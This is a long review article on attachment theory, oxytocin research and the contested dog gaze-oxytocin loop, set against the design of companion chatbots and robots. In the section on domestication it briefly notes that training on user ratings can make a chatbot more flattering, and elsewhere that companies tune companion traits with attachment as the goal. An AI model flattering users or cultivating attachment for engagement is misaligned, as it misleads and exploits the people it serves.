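# Designing AI to elicit the attachment that people form with dogs

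## What attachment is and what companion AI is

Many people form a lasting bond with a dog. They turn to it when they are upset and grieve when it dies. Makers of companion robots and chatbots now build products meant to elicit a similar bond, and some of the robots copy a dog's body and habits. Psychologists usually describe the human side of such bonds with attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their parents. Biologists have studied the hormone oxytocin as a possible marker of the bond. Both ideas are decades older than companion AI, and people who write about companion AI borrow them, often loosely.

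### Attachment and caregiving

The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby proposed that human infants have an attachment system, a built-in disposition to keep close to a familiar caregiver. Observers can't see this disposition directly, only the attachment behaviour, such as crying, smiling and crawling, that brings infant and caregiver together. *The Emergence of the Disorganized/Disoriented (D) Attachment Classification, 1979–1982*, a history of one branch of the field, traces this distinction to Bowlby, along with the evolutionary explanation that infants who stayed near an adult were safer from predators and exposure. Bowlby, who had worked with children evacuated by the British authorities during the Second World War, expected any infant to treat separation as a sign of danger, and so to protest and try to get the caregiver back.

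His colleague Mary Ainsworth built a laboratory procedure, the Strange Situation, that lets researchers watch this happen. A one-year-old plays in an unfamiliar room with the mother, who leaves and later returns. According to Ainsworth (1979), the babies researchers now call securely attached explore the room while the mother is there, explore less and often become distressed when she leaves, and seek contact with her when she returns.

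That short scene contains the four markers by which psychologists recognise an attachment. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a working paper from Harvard Business School, applies the same four to chatbots:

- Staying close to the figure, or "proximity maintenance". The infant crawls after the parent.
- Distress at separation. The infant cries when the parent leaves, and an adult grieves after a death.
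- Turning to the figure for comfort, which makes the figure a "safe haven". A frightened child runs to the parent and calms down.
- Exploring more confidently because of the figure, who then serves as a "secure base". The child crosses the room to a new toy because the parent is sitting behind.

Ainsworth, in *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989), treated attachment as one kind of affectional bond, a long-lasting tie to a partner who is "important as a unique individual and is interchangeable with none other". People seek closeness and grieve at loss in all affectional bonds, so these signs alone don't make a bond an attachment. An attachment also involves security, meaning comfort from the partner together with the confidence to go off and do something else. Some attachments are insecure, though, so Ainsworth required only that the person seek a closeness that would bring security if they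 found it. A child who clings to an unreliable parent is therefore still attached.

Parents respond to infants through a different system, which psychologists call the caregiving system. It motivates an adult to come near, protect and soothe when an infant cries. *Wait Up!*, an essay on attachment and power, quotes Bowlby's line that babies "beguile and enslave mothers". Ainsworth declined to call a mother's bond to her child an attachment because the mother, however devoted, does not normally rely on the baby for her own security.

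One relationship can involve both the attachment and caregiving systems. Ainsworth's examples are long marriages, in which each partner at times leans on the other, and army friendships, in which soldiers protect each other and feel safer together. The same is true of a bond with an animal or a machine. Someone may go to a dog for comfort, look after it because it seems to need them, or both. A designer who wants people to stay with a product can make it comforting or make it seem to need comfort, and these call for quite different features.

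### Oxytocin and its measurement

Nerve cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, produce oxytocin, a chain of nine amino acids. It is best known for its role in birth, nursing and social bonding. Touch, warmth and stroking can also release it, usually between individuals who trust each other, according to *Psychosocial and Psychophysiological Effects of Human-Animal Interactions* (Beetz, Uvnäs-Moberg and colleagues, 2012).

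Oxytocin's popular reputation as a social elixir is too simple. In *Advances in human oxytocin measurement*, Tabak, Leng and colleagues (2022) recount how the press adopted that view after a report that an oxytocin nasal spray made people more trusting. Other researchers then had trouble repeating the result. Oxytocin also rises under stress, so a rise is compatible with affection but isn't evidence of it. Studies have linked higher levels in the blood to social stress among strangers and, in women, to anxiety about a relationship after a quarrel.

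Oxytocin is also hard to measure where it matters. Researchers who study bonding want to know what it does in the brain, but sampling the fluid around the brain requires a needle in the lower spine, so they mostly collect blood, saliva or urine. The body can release oxytocin into the bloodstream and the brain independently. Tabak and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a pooling of many studies, that found no correlation at rest between levels in blood and in the fluid around the brain. It found a moderate correlation after a stressful event, but only in non-human animals, and nobody had made the comparison in people after a specific task. Oxytocin also disappears from blood much faster than from the fluid around the brain, so a single blood sample can miss a pulse of the hormone.

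Inferring a bond in the brain from oxytocin in urine requires assuming that urine levels track blood levels and that blood levels track brain levels. The evidence for both assumptions is weak. Beetz and colleagues, who believe that oxytocin explains much of the good that animals do people, concede that researchers do not generally accept urinary oxytocin as a valid measure even of the hormone circulating in the body. They cite a comparison that found no significant correlation between oxytocin levels in urine and those in either blood or saliva. This matters for the best-known biological claim about dogs, a proposed loop in which gaze and affection raise oxytocin in both dog and owner, because its support comes from urine samples.

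### What attachment is not

People can like a thing, or use it every day, without being attached to it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, includes comments from American chatbot users. One would swap their AI tool for a better one "with zero emotional response", so they have a favourite product but no attachment to it. Another calls ChatGPT "Bestie" and counts it as a friend, which may be attachment, though the nickname is weak evidence.

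Anthropomorphism, attributing human thoughts or feelings to something that is not human, is also different from attachment, which concerns what the thing has come to mean to a person. People very easily slip into treating machines as social actors, but someone can thank a voice assistant and forget about it a minute later. Conversely, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, interviewed heavy users of chatbots and found some who had grown deeply attached while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience.

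Fans can feel close to a singer who has no idea they exist. Psychologists call such one-sided ties parasocial. De Freitas allows that attachment can operate in them, since it does not strictly need a mutual relationship. But a celebrity does not answer individual fans or appeal to them for care. Fandom is therefore a limited comparison for dogs, which respond to their owners, and for chatbots, which at least produce responses to their users.

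People most often confuse attachment with dependence. Ainsworth (1969), in *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment*, distinguished the two by what matters to the person. In dependency, what matters is receiving something such as help, attention or approval, and it hardly matters who provides it. Attachment is to a specific individual and lasts through absence and bad treatment. Unlike dependence, it need not imply helplessness. Her distinction applies fairly well to chatbots. Someone who needs reassurance every night and would take it from any app is emotionally dependent but not attached. Someone attached to one particular chatbot might manage perfectly well without it for a week.

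Emotional dependence means relying on a companion for comfort or to manage one's mood, and it can be harmless. It becomes problematic when the person loses control over their use, lets it displace other parts of life or continues despite harm. Calling the pattern an addiction is a stronger claim, because it implies a disorder. Psychologists disagree about which of these terms describes people's use of chatbots. De Freitas argues for attachment, but *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies which found that the evidence established neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction.

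### Kinds of companion AI

Companion chatbots are programs that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, and some companies build them solely for that purpose. Replika, launched in 2017, is the standard example. Users name their Replika, design its appearance and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. It can hold voice calls and keeps a memory of past conversations. Manoli and colleagues report that Replika had more than 30 million users by August 2024, while De Freitas reports 2.5 million. The larger figure presumably counts everyone who ever signed up. De Freitas also lists XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, at over 660 million users, and Character.AI, where users talk to a large cast of fictional characters, at 28 million active users.

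Character.AI's figure is now out of date. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as it announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and had chosen a buyer by early December. The deal covers the platform, its AI models and 21 million user accounts, and a court hearing is still to come, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company expects the service to keep running under its new owner, as it wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If no suitable bidder had appeared, it would have closed the platform and users would have lost their characters.

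General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have a different purpose, but people use them for company anyway. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a woman from Massachusetts who said she began using AI in 2023 for small jobs, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she and a customised Claude had exchanged declarations of love. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said. Her case is extreme, but it is fairly common for people to start using a chatbot for errands and end up confiding in it. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some ChatGPT users confided in it, and some Replika users used theirs for help with writing.

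More people probably use general assistants for companionship than use dedicated companion apps. Of the Americans the Elon researchers class as AI companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Britain looks similar. In a December 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, reported in the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), 31% of regular users of language models turned to them for personal and emotional support. Only a small minority talked to characters on companion apps.

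Companion robots are physical machines built for company, often in the shape of an animal. Well-known examples are Sony's robot dog AIBO and the robot seal Paro. Figures for their use are scarce. The maker of ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older adults, says users average 50 interactions a day with it, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (May 2026). That figure measures only how much the robot is used in homes that already have one.

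### How many people use it, and how many bond

Estimates of how many people use AI for company vary widely with the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people run in February, found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. When Pew asked about purposes, 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 4% said they used them for companionship.

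The Elon researchers put the figure at 27% of adult internet users. They counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months to share experiences, ask for personal advice, role-play or amuse themselves. Entertainment was the most common of these uses. A fifth of the group had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. So the 27% and the 4% do not really conflict, but quoting 27% as the share of Americans with an AI companion is misleading.

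Young people are the most likely to try companion AI. De Freitas cites a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% did so daily. Axios reports that nearly 80% of adults aged 18 to 34 in the United States and Britain had some experience with chatbots for companionship, a figure from Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge.

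Far fewer people in the same research felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system. The share was under 10% among those aged 25 to 34, and no other age group had a higher share. The share among all 18- to 34-year-olds must therefore also be below 10%, so at most about one in eight of those who had tried AI companionship felt such a bond.

The Elon survey suggests a similar number. Of its companion users, 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. Those are roughly 10%, 8% and 6% of all adult American internet users, and even 6% is millions of people. None of these answers establishes an attachment. Missing something a lot resembles distress at separation, but that is only one of the four markers, and people don't predict their own feelings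 very reliably.

What users feel for an AI companion may have something in common with what people feel for a pet. In De Freitas's comparison, pets and AI companions both, at least in part, respond to the person, are available when wanted, seldom judge, and prompt people to care for them. The two acquired these features differently. Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years, and each dog has its own needs. A company chooses its AI companion's traits, measures how users respond, and can change those traits in the next update with attachment as the goal.

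## The gaze and oxytocin loop between dogs and their owners

The Japanese researcher Miho Nagasawa and her colleagues proposed the loop between gaze and oxytocin in a 2015 paper in *Science*, *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds*. It has four steps:

1. The dog looks at its owner's face.
2. The owner's oxytocin rises.
3. The owner strokes the dog and talks to it more.
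4. The dog's oxytocin rises, so it looks at the owner more, and the cycle starts again.

Researchers had already described a similar loop between human mothers and infants. Nagasawa's team found no sign of such a loop in wolves, so they argued that dogs acquired theirs during domestication.

The paper combines three claims. The evidence that friendly contact can raise oxytocin is fairly good, at least for dogs. The evidence that the dog's gaze drives the rise is weak, and the evidence that the loop evolved as wolves became dogs is even weaker.

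### The two experiments of 2015

Thirty owners (24 women and 6 men) took part in the first experiment with their dogs (15 male and 15 female). Nagasawa's team collected urine from each owner and dog before and after they interacted for 30 minutes. The team divided the dogs into long-gaze and short-gaze groups, based on how long each dog looked at its owner. They also repeated the procedure with 11 wolves and the people who had hand-reared them.

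In five minutes of free interaction, the dogs gazed at their owners for an average of 58 seconds and the wolves for a fifth of a second, according to a follow-up by Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*. The wolves' owners still talked to their animals for 23 seconds and touched them for 34, compared with 29 and 55 seconds for the dogs' owners.

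Oxytocin rose in the long-gaze dogs and their owners, but not in the short-gaze dogs, the wolves or the wolves' owners. Among all the dog owners, those whose dogs gazed at them more tended to have larger increases (r = 0.53). Changes in the dogs' oxytocin also correlated with changes in their owners'.

This correlation doesn't establish the cause, because stroking a dog a lot might both prolong the shared gaze and raise the owner's oxytocin. The team therefore ran a second experiment, spraying oxytocin or salt water into the noses of a new group of dogs. The owners had to avoid active contact, so that any effect on them would have to start with the dog.

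Female dogs given an oxytocin spray looked at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose although they had received none. Male dogs did not show this effect. Medical News Today reported 150% more gazing and a 300% rise in the owners' oxytocin, but neither percentage appears in the main text of the paper. The dogs' own urinary oxytocin did not rise, so the experiment did not complete the loop. Nagasawa's team later suggested that the limits on the owners' behaviour had interrupted it. The team did not give the spray to the wolves, and Takefumi Kikusui, one of the researchers, said that doing so would be "very, very dangerous". Only the first experiment therefore provides evidence about the difference between dogs and wolves.

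### Whether friendly contact raises oxytocin

Blood samples give the clearest picture of how oxytocin changes from minute to minute. *Oxytocin and Cortisol Levels in Dog Owners and Their Dogs* (Petersson, Uvnäs-Moberg and colleagues, 2017) analyses an experiment with ten women and their male Labradors. Each woman stroked and talked to her dog for three minutes while a nurse and an animal caretaker drew blood from both through catheters. The dogs' average oxytocin rose by about half in those three minutes, from 156 to 237 picomoles per litre, and was almost back to its starting level by the fifteenth minute. The owners' average rose only 7%, from 169 to 181.

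In that experiment, the women with the lowest oxytocin touched their dogs most often, and the dogs with the lowest oxytocin received the most stroking, which does not fit the simple story. Petersson and colleagues speculate that people who are low in oxytocin need more contact. They may be right, but they tested many correlations on ten pairs, and some will have turned up by chance.

Studies of saliva agree with the blood samples, at least for dogs. De Santis, Soncin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 of them in *A Scoping Review on Salivary Oxytocin and Vasopressin Measurement in the Dog*. In three studies, dogs received five to ten minutes of controlled friendly contact, such as petting and gentle talk. Their oxytocin rose in all three, with unfamiliar people as well as familiar ones, but it fell in dogs that resisted the saliva sponge or failed to relax during stroking. Neither a half-hour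 walk with the owner nor working sessions as a therapy dog changed oxytocin levels.

Children seem to respond too. *Science Update*, a bulletin from the American child health institute NICHD, describes a study in which children had the most oxytocin in their saliva when they played with the family dog, less with an unfamiliar dog, and the least without a dog. The family dogs' oxytocin also rose.

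The most careful test of owners and dogs together found nothing. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, recruited 20 women and their dogs. They chose women because earlier studies had found larger rises in women than in men. In the main condition the owner sat on cushions for 15 minutes and stroked her dog, talked to it and looked into its eyes. The other conditions separated the possible causes:

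- A person the dog knew slightly did the cuddling.
- The owner cuddled another dog that she knew slightly.
- The owner stroked her own dog with an artificial hand, facing away in dark sunglasses and saying nothing.
- The owner, or the other person, cuddled a furry toy dog and ignored the real one.

The researchers collected urine before each session and about an hour after it. Across all conditions, the dogs' average rose from 65.6 to 68.2 picograms of oxytocin per milligram of creatinine, a waste product used to correct for diluted urine. The owners' average rose from 52.4 to 58.8. Neither change was statistically significant, and no condition differed reliably from the others. Oxytocin rose by more than 10% in eight dogs after their owner cuddled them, and in eight after their owner cuddled the toy. Among the owners, 13 had a rise after cuddling their dog and 14 after using the artificial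 hand. The owners' reported attachment to their dogs made no difference either.

Powell, Edwards and colleagues also found no clear rise in oxytocin in *Canine Endogenous Oxytocin Responses to Dog-Walking and Affiliative Human–Dog Interactions* (2019). They tested 26 dogs in and around their own homes in Sydney. After 15 minutes of affection from the owner, the dogs' urinary oxytocin had risen by an average of 7 picograms per milligram of creatinine, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 27 to a rise of 41. That range is too wide to rule out a real rise. All the dogs were also male, and in 2015 the nasal spray had worked only on females.

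The failures all come from urine samples, which might hide a rise for several reasons. The Labradors' response was over within a quarter of an hour, but a urine sample mixes everything that has reached the bladder since it was last empty. Dogs seldom empty their bladders completely, as Marshall-Pescini and colleagues point out, so old urine dilutes the new. Storage may also have affected the results. When their laboratory re-tested the same samples after one, three and five and a half months, the readings had shifted in no consistent direction, and the samples in the cuddling study had been stored for more than four months on average. The team also used a different type of test from the 2015 experiments, one that may be more sensitive to other substances in the sample. They doubted that the change of test could explain everything, because an earlier study with the older type had also found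 no rise in dogs.

Oxytocin is also hard to measure in saliva. De Santis and colleagues found that average levels in dogs' saliva ranged from about 100 picograms per millilitre in some studies to over 3,000 in others. Results from different commercial test kits agree poorly, possibly because the kits detect different forms of the hormone. In one study of stroking, the choice of antibody in the test changed which results were statistically significant.

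Noisy measurements can hide a real effect, but they can also produce a false one when samples are small and journals prefer positive results. Powell and colleagues suspect that earlier studies of dogs were nearly unanimous partly because of selective publication. The editorial of a special issue on the subject, *Oxytocin and Social Behaviour in Dogs and Other (Self-)Domesticated Species*, also describes the literature as apparently biased toward positive results.

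Even so, friendly contact probably raises oxytocin in dogs briefly, since both blood and saliva measurements show a rise. The rises in adult owners are smaller and less consistent. A rise is also not specific to attachment. Petting by strangers raises dogs' oxytocin, and so does food, according to *Where Do We Stand in the Domestic Dog (Canis familiaris) Positive-Emotion Assessment*, a review of how researchers measure positive emotion in dogs.

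### Whether gaze drives the rise

People being friendly to a dog usually stroke it, talk to it and look at it at the same time, so most of these experiments cannot isolate the effect of gaze. In the few that separate these behaviours, touch tends to have the stronger effect. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues cite a comparison in which stroking was the best trigger of oxytocin in dogs. In another experiment, described in the review of positive emotion, the return of a familiar person raised a dog's oxytocin, but it stayed up only if the person touched and talked to the dog.

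Those results concern dogs, but the 2015 loop also requires gaze to raise oxytocin in the owner. The best evidence for that is the nasal-spray experiment, because the researchers decided which dogs received oxytocin. Something the treated females did apparently raised their owners' oxytocin, and gaze is the obvious candidate because it increased. But the researchers didn't control the dogs' gaze, so the owners may have been responding to something else.

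The 2017 follow-up makes this a serious possibility. Nagasawa and colleagues repeated the nasal-spray experiment with 22 dogs of Japanese breeds, mostly Shiba, which are genetically closer to wolves than European breeds. Each dog received oxytocin on one visit and salt water on another, at least a month apart. After each spray, the dog spent 30 minutes in a room with its owner and two strangers, who could pet it only if it touched them first. Oxytocin again made the dogs look at their owners for longer, this time in males as well as females.

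If gaze raises owners' oxytocin, the owners of the male dogs should have had a rise too, but only the owners of treated females did. The team also ran a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay constant. Touch and the dog's sex both predicted the change in the owner's oxytocin, though more touching went with a smaller rise. Gaze did not predict the change. The regression therefore does not support an effect of gaze, though with six factors and only 28 observations, it could have missed a modest one.

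The special issue's editorial counts this experiment as a conceptual replication of the earlier work. That is fair for the link from the dog's oxytocin to the dog's gaze, but not for the link from gaze to the owner's oxytocin, which the popular version of the story depends on. In another trial in the same issue, which used a version of the Strange Situation, nasal oxytocin did not make dogs seek more closeness or contact with their owners, and in the opening phase it made them seek less. So the link from oxytocin to the dog's behaviour seems to hold for gaze but not for affection in general.

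It is also unclear whether dogs or their owners find mutual gaze pleasant. When the Japanese dogs had received oxytocin, their owners' hearts beat faster and less variably, which Nagasawa and colleagues interpret as tension or arousal. Tops, Huijbregts and Buisman-Pijlman (2018), in a commentary that reuses the title *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, propose that the oxytocin was part of coping with a mild threat. Dogs use eye contact to threaten one another, and here there were also two strangers in the room and an owner who was behaving oddly by not reaching out. On this account, the body releases oxytocin to calm alarm, and touch reassures both dog and owner, so they need less oxytocin. That would explain why more touching went with a smaller rise in oxytocin, which is hard to explain on the reward account.

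In a later heart-rate study, *Dogs showed lower parasympathetic activity during mutual gazing while owners did not*, dogs' parasympathetic nerves, which slow the heart and calm the body, were less active when the dogs looked at their owners than when they looked at a stranger. The owners showed no detectable change. These results fit the threat account a little better than the reward account, but the researchers did not restrict movement, so the dogs may simply have been moving more when they looked at their owners.

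### Whether the loop evolved during domestication

The argument that domestication produced the loop rests on the contrast between dogs and wolves in the first experiment of the 2015 paper, *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data in a commentary of the same title and found that the contrast was much weaker than it looked.

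Women made up 82% of the dog owners in the analysis but only 55% of the wolf owners, and an earlier study had found that oxytocin rose in women after contact with their dogs but not in men. In the 2015 data, it rose in the women, whichever animal they had, and stayed level or fell slightly in the men. A randomly chosen woman from the sample had a larger increase than a randomly chosen man 69% of the time. A randomly chosen dog owner had a larger increase than a randomly chosen wolf owner only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The effect of sex just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), while the effect of species was far from it (p = 0.662).

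The owners' sex could therefore explain the difference between the wolf and dog groups, but this has not been established. In the Japanese-breed experiment, where about half the owners were men, the owner's sex made no significant difference. The wolves and dogs had also grown up differently, and their owners started with different oxytocin levels, so the wolf owners' levels may have had less room to rise.

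Kekecs and colleagues also objected to the statistics. Nagasawa's team had concluded that dog owners and wolf owners differed because the relationship between gaze and oxytocin was significant in dog owners but not in wolf owners. That conclusion does not follow, because one result can fall just inside the significance threshold and another just outside it while the underlying relationships are almost the same. The proper test is whether the relationship itself differs between the groups, which statisticians call an interaction. When Kekecs and colleagues ran that test on the same data, they found no significant interaction in the owners or in the animals.

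The small number of wolves makes this problem worse. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 in a sample of 28, the number of dogs in the analysis, but about 0.60 in a sample of 11, the number of wolves. The correlation in dogs was 0.53, so the same correlation in wolves would not have been significant.

Kekecs and colleagues estimated the risk by drawing many random samples of 11 from the dog data, where they knew the relationship was present. In 71% of these samples, the relationship was not statistically significant. The experiment would therefore usually have failed to detect the relationship in wolves even if wolves were just like dogs. They also calculated that if the true correlation is 0.53 in dogs and zero in wolves, an experiment would need 44 wolves and 44 dogs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because hand-reared wolves are scarce,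 they suggested measuring the same 11 wolves and 11 dogs four times each.

They thought the experiment had produced important knowledge about a loop between animals and their owners, and denied only that it had shown the loop to be specific to dogs or a product of domestication.

Fiset and Plourde (2015) had already raised four other doubts, in a commentary that also reused the title *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds*:

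- Nobody had checked whether puppies and their own mothers show the same rise when they reunite, perhaps through licking or tail wagging. If they do, the loop may be a dog's response to any caregiver, with nothing specific to humans about it.
- All the dogs were adults. They might have learned over their lives that looking at people pays off.
- The short-gaze dogs had no rise in oxytocin, although they descend from the same domesticated ancestors.
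- At least one member of the research group took part with his own two dogs, although the paper stated that participants did not know the purpose of the experiment.

The point about learning is the most damaging because it offers a complete alternative to the evolutionary explanation. The point about short-gaze dogs is a weaker argument against evolution, since evolved traits vary between individuals. But it does limit how much the loop can explain, because many people presumably love dogs that seldom look at them. In *Dogs’ Gazing Behavior to Humans Is Related to Their Liveliness*, about a third of the dogs hardly looked at anyone during a one-minute test, and only about a quarter looked mainly at their owner.

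Nagasawa's team does not seem to have answered either commentary directly, and their 2017 paper cites neither. The closest thing to a new test is *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release* (Wirobski, Range and colleagues, 2021). It compared ten wolves with eleven dogs at the Wolf Science Center in Austria, which raises both by hand in the same way and keeps them in packs. Each animal could come to the fence for five minutes of petting, either from the woman who had raised it or from another woman it knew, and then did a short training session for pieces of sausage. On another day, it got the sausage without the human interaction.

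The wolves and dogs both preferred the woman who had raised them, but time in contact with people had no effect on urinary oxytocin in either species. Their oxytocin was highest after the sausage alone. It was also higher after a session with the less familiar woman than after one with the woman who had raised them. This is the opposite of what one would expect if oxytocin tracked the strength of a bond, but it fits the idea that oxytocin helps with mild stress. The women's oxytocin did not change after contact with either species.

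The researchers then tested ten pet dogs. The dogs' oxytocin was higher the longer they spent in contact with their owners, but contact with a familiar person who wasn't their owner had no such effect. Wirobski and colleagues conclude that life as a pet, rather than domestication, accounts for the response.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence in the 2015 paper. The team tested only ten wolves, one fewer than in the 2015 study. They analysed the pet dogs separately from the pack dogs, so they too inferred a difference from a significant result in one group and a null result in another. Half of the pet dogs were neutered and none of the pack animals were, and sex hormones affect oxytocin. The experiment also measured petting rather than gaze, so it does not directly test the loop. It still removes much of the reason to think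 the species differ, because wolves and dogs with the same upbringing had similar hormonal responses. Nobody has yet compared gaze and oxytocin in enough wolves and dogs with matched upbringings to settle the question.

### The "hijacking" interpretation

*Science* published the 2015 paper with a commentary, *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway* (MacLean and Hare, 2015), that has shaped how people talk about it. Evolution often puts old mechanisms to new uses, and MacLean and Hare suggest that the loop between gaze and oxytocin first evolved to bond human mothers and children. In their account, dogs then only had to look and behave enough like infants to trigger it, and so have "taken advantage of our parental sensitivities". In the terms of attachment theory, the dog's stare activates its owner's caregiving system. As support, they cite a brain-imaging study in which pictures of a mother's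 own child and of her own dog activated a common network of areas related to emotion, reward and affiliation.

The word "hijack" suggests that dogs exploit people, but MacLean and Hare think dogs probably find the exchange rewarding too. They also wrote that the findings would have far-reaching implications if they "stand the test of time". The wolf comparison has not held up so far, and the role of gaze is in doubt.

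Part of their interpretation could hold even if gaze doesn't trigger the response and oxytocin doesn't carry it, since people may well respond to dogs through a system that evolved for children. The brain-imaging result is consistent with that, although people could also show similar activity for anything they love. A puppy could learn which behaviour works on its owners, much as Fiset and Plourde propose, without any special adaptation. The human response is also the part of the interpretation that matters for companion robots and chatbots, which have no oxytocin. Whether selection shaped dogs to appeal to human caregivers is a separate question, and the better evidence on it comes from dogs' genes and faces.

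## How dogs came to draw human care, and what they give in return

Selection can produce an animal that people want to look after even if nobody sets out to make one. Suppose some wolves around human camps had faces or habits that people liked, and their pups inherited them. Those wolves would have raised more pups if people tolerated them more or left them more food, and the next generation would have been slightly more appealing on average. Over thousands of years, a mild preference could produce a different animal, much as training on users' ratings can make a chatbot more flattering even if nobody asked for that.

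Biologists disagree about which traits first led people to care for dogs. *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage* (Waller, Peirce and colleagues, 2013) describes a common view that wolves domesticated themselves. In this view, the tamer wolves scavenged around early farming settlements, and puppy-like looks came later as a by-product of lower aggression. The timing doesn't fit well with *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (Kaminski, Waller and colleagues, 2019), which puts domestication more than 33,000 years ago, long before farming. Any scavenging therefore probably began around hunters' camps. The 2013 paper suggests that people's liking for infant-like looks already influenced domestication early on. If so, dogs with such looks should get more care, and dogs should differ from wolves in the features that produce them.

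### Infant-like faces and the raised eyebrow

Human babies have large foreheads, and large eyes for the size of their faces. Adults find these features cute, and seeing them makes adults more willing to care for a baby. People prefer the same features in dogs, cats and teddy bears. Most adult dogs have a shorter snout and a wider skull than a wolf, so they look more like wolf puppies than adult wolves. Dogs can also make their eyes look bigger by raising the inner ends of their eyebrows, an expression people call "puppy dog eyes".

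Much of the evidence for these preferences comes from people choosing between pictures, a choice that has no consequences for them. Waller's team instead studied real adoptions from four English shelters. An experimenter stood in front of each dog's kennel with one hand held out while a camera filmed the dog for two minutes. The team counted the dog's facial movements and noted how many days it waited for a home. They excluded two dogs with unusually long waits, which left 27, all of bull breeds.

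Dogs that raised their inner eyebrows more often were adopted sooner (the rank correlation between eyebrow raises and waiting time was −0.50). On the fitted curve, a dog with five raises in two minutes would wait about 50 days, and a dog with ten would wait about 35. Dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer, which is surprising if adopters were looking for friendliness.

The result is fragile, because Waller and colleagues tested a dozen relationships and concede that none would be significant after a standard correction for running so many tests. Even if the link is real, adopters may have been responding to something other than infant-like eyes, since a raised inner eyebrow also looks like human sadness and exposes more of the white of the eye. Adopters' tastes can shape later generations only if the adopted dogs breed, which neutering prevents.

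To look for signs of past selection, Kaminski and colleagues dissected the faces of six dogs and four grey wolves. The dogs had a small separate muscle that lifted the inner eyebrow, where the wolves had only a few fibres or a tendon. One dog, a Siberian husky, lacked one of the muscles around the eye, but the paper's text and table disagree about which. The team also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves while a stranger stood in front of them for two minutes. The dogs raised their inner eyebrows a median of ten times and the wolves twice, and only the dogs made the strongest movements. The team concluded that people, probably without realising it, had favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows.

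Later dissections have undermined the anatomical part of that argument. *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reports a well-developed eyebrow muscle in all ten coyotes examined. Genetic tests on four of them found no significant dog ancestry, so interbreeding with dogs is unlikely to explain the muscle. *Beyond Domestication* (De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports the muscle in all 12 specimens from four South American species, whose ancestors split from those of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago. Other researchers have reported it in foxes and African wild dogs. The simplest explanation is that a distant common ancestor had the muscle and grey wolves lost most of it. But the evidence about grey wolves still comes from only four animals, two of them from Michigan, where wolves have interbred with other species.

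Domestication may still have changed how the muscle works. De Souza-Junior and colleagues cite a comparison in which dogs' facial muscles had more fast fibres, which suit quick expressions, and wolves' had more slow ones, which suit long howls.

It is also unclear whether dogs raise their eyebrows to communicate. In *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs*, dogs did it more when a person faced them than when she turned her back. But in *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, by Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021), dogs did it more when a machine gave them food and nobody was there, and 94% of the raises came with an eye movement. Both findings could be right, because a dog has to move its eyes to look up at a face. The answer hardly matters for the evolutionary argument, because people can favour an expression they find touching even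 if the dog means nothing by it.

### Genes for sociability

Dogs' eagerness to approach people is probably a better candidate for selection than their eyebrows, and it is partly inherited. Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues (2024), in *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state*, cite a heritability of 0.23 for social interaction with people, meaning that genetic differences account for about a quarter of the variation among the dogs measured. Heritability also differs by breed. For willingness to make contact with people, it was 0.38 in German shepherds and 0.03 in Rottweilers.

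In 2017 Bridgett vonHoldt and her colleagues linked this sociability to a region of dog chromosome 6. The review *The sociability spectrum* says an earlier comparison of 85 dog breeds with grey wolves had already pointed to that region. People who lack the matching region on one copy of chromosome 7 have Williams-Beuren syndrome, which makes them extremely sociable and alters the shape of their faces. VonHoldt's team identified four places in the dog region where some animals have a mobile piece of DNA and others don't. Animals with more copies of the newer variants tended to be more sociable with people.

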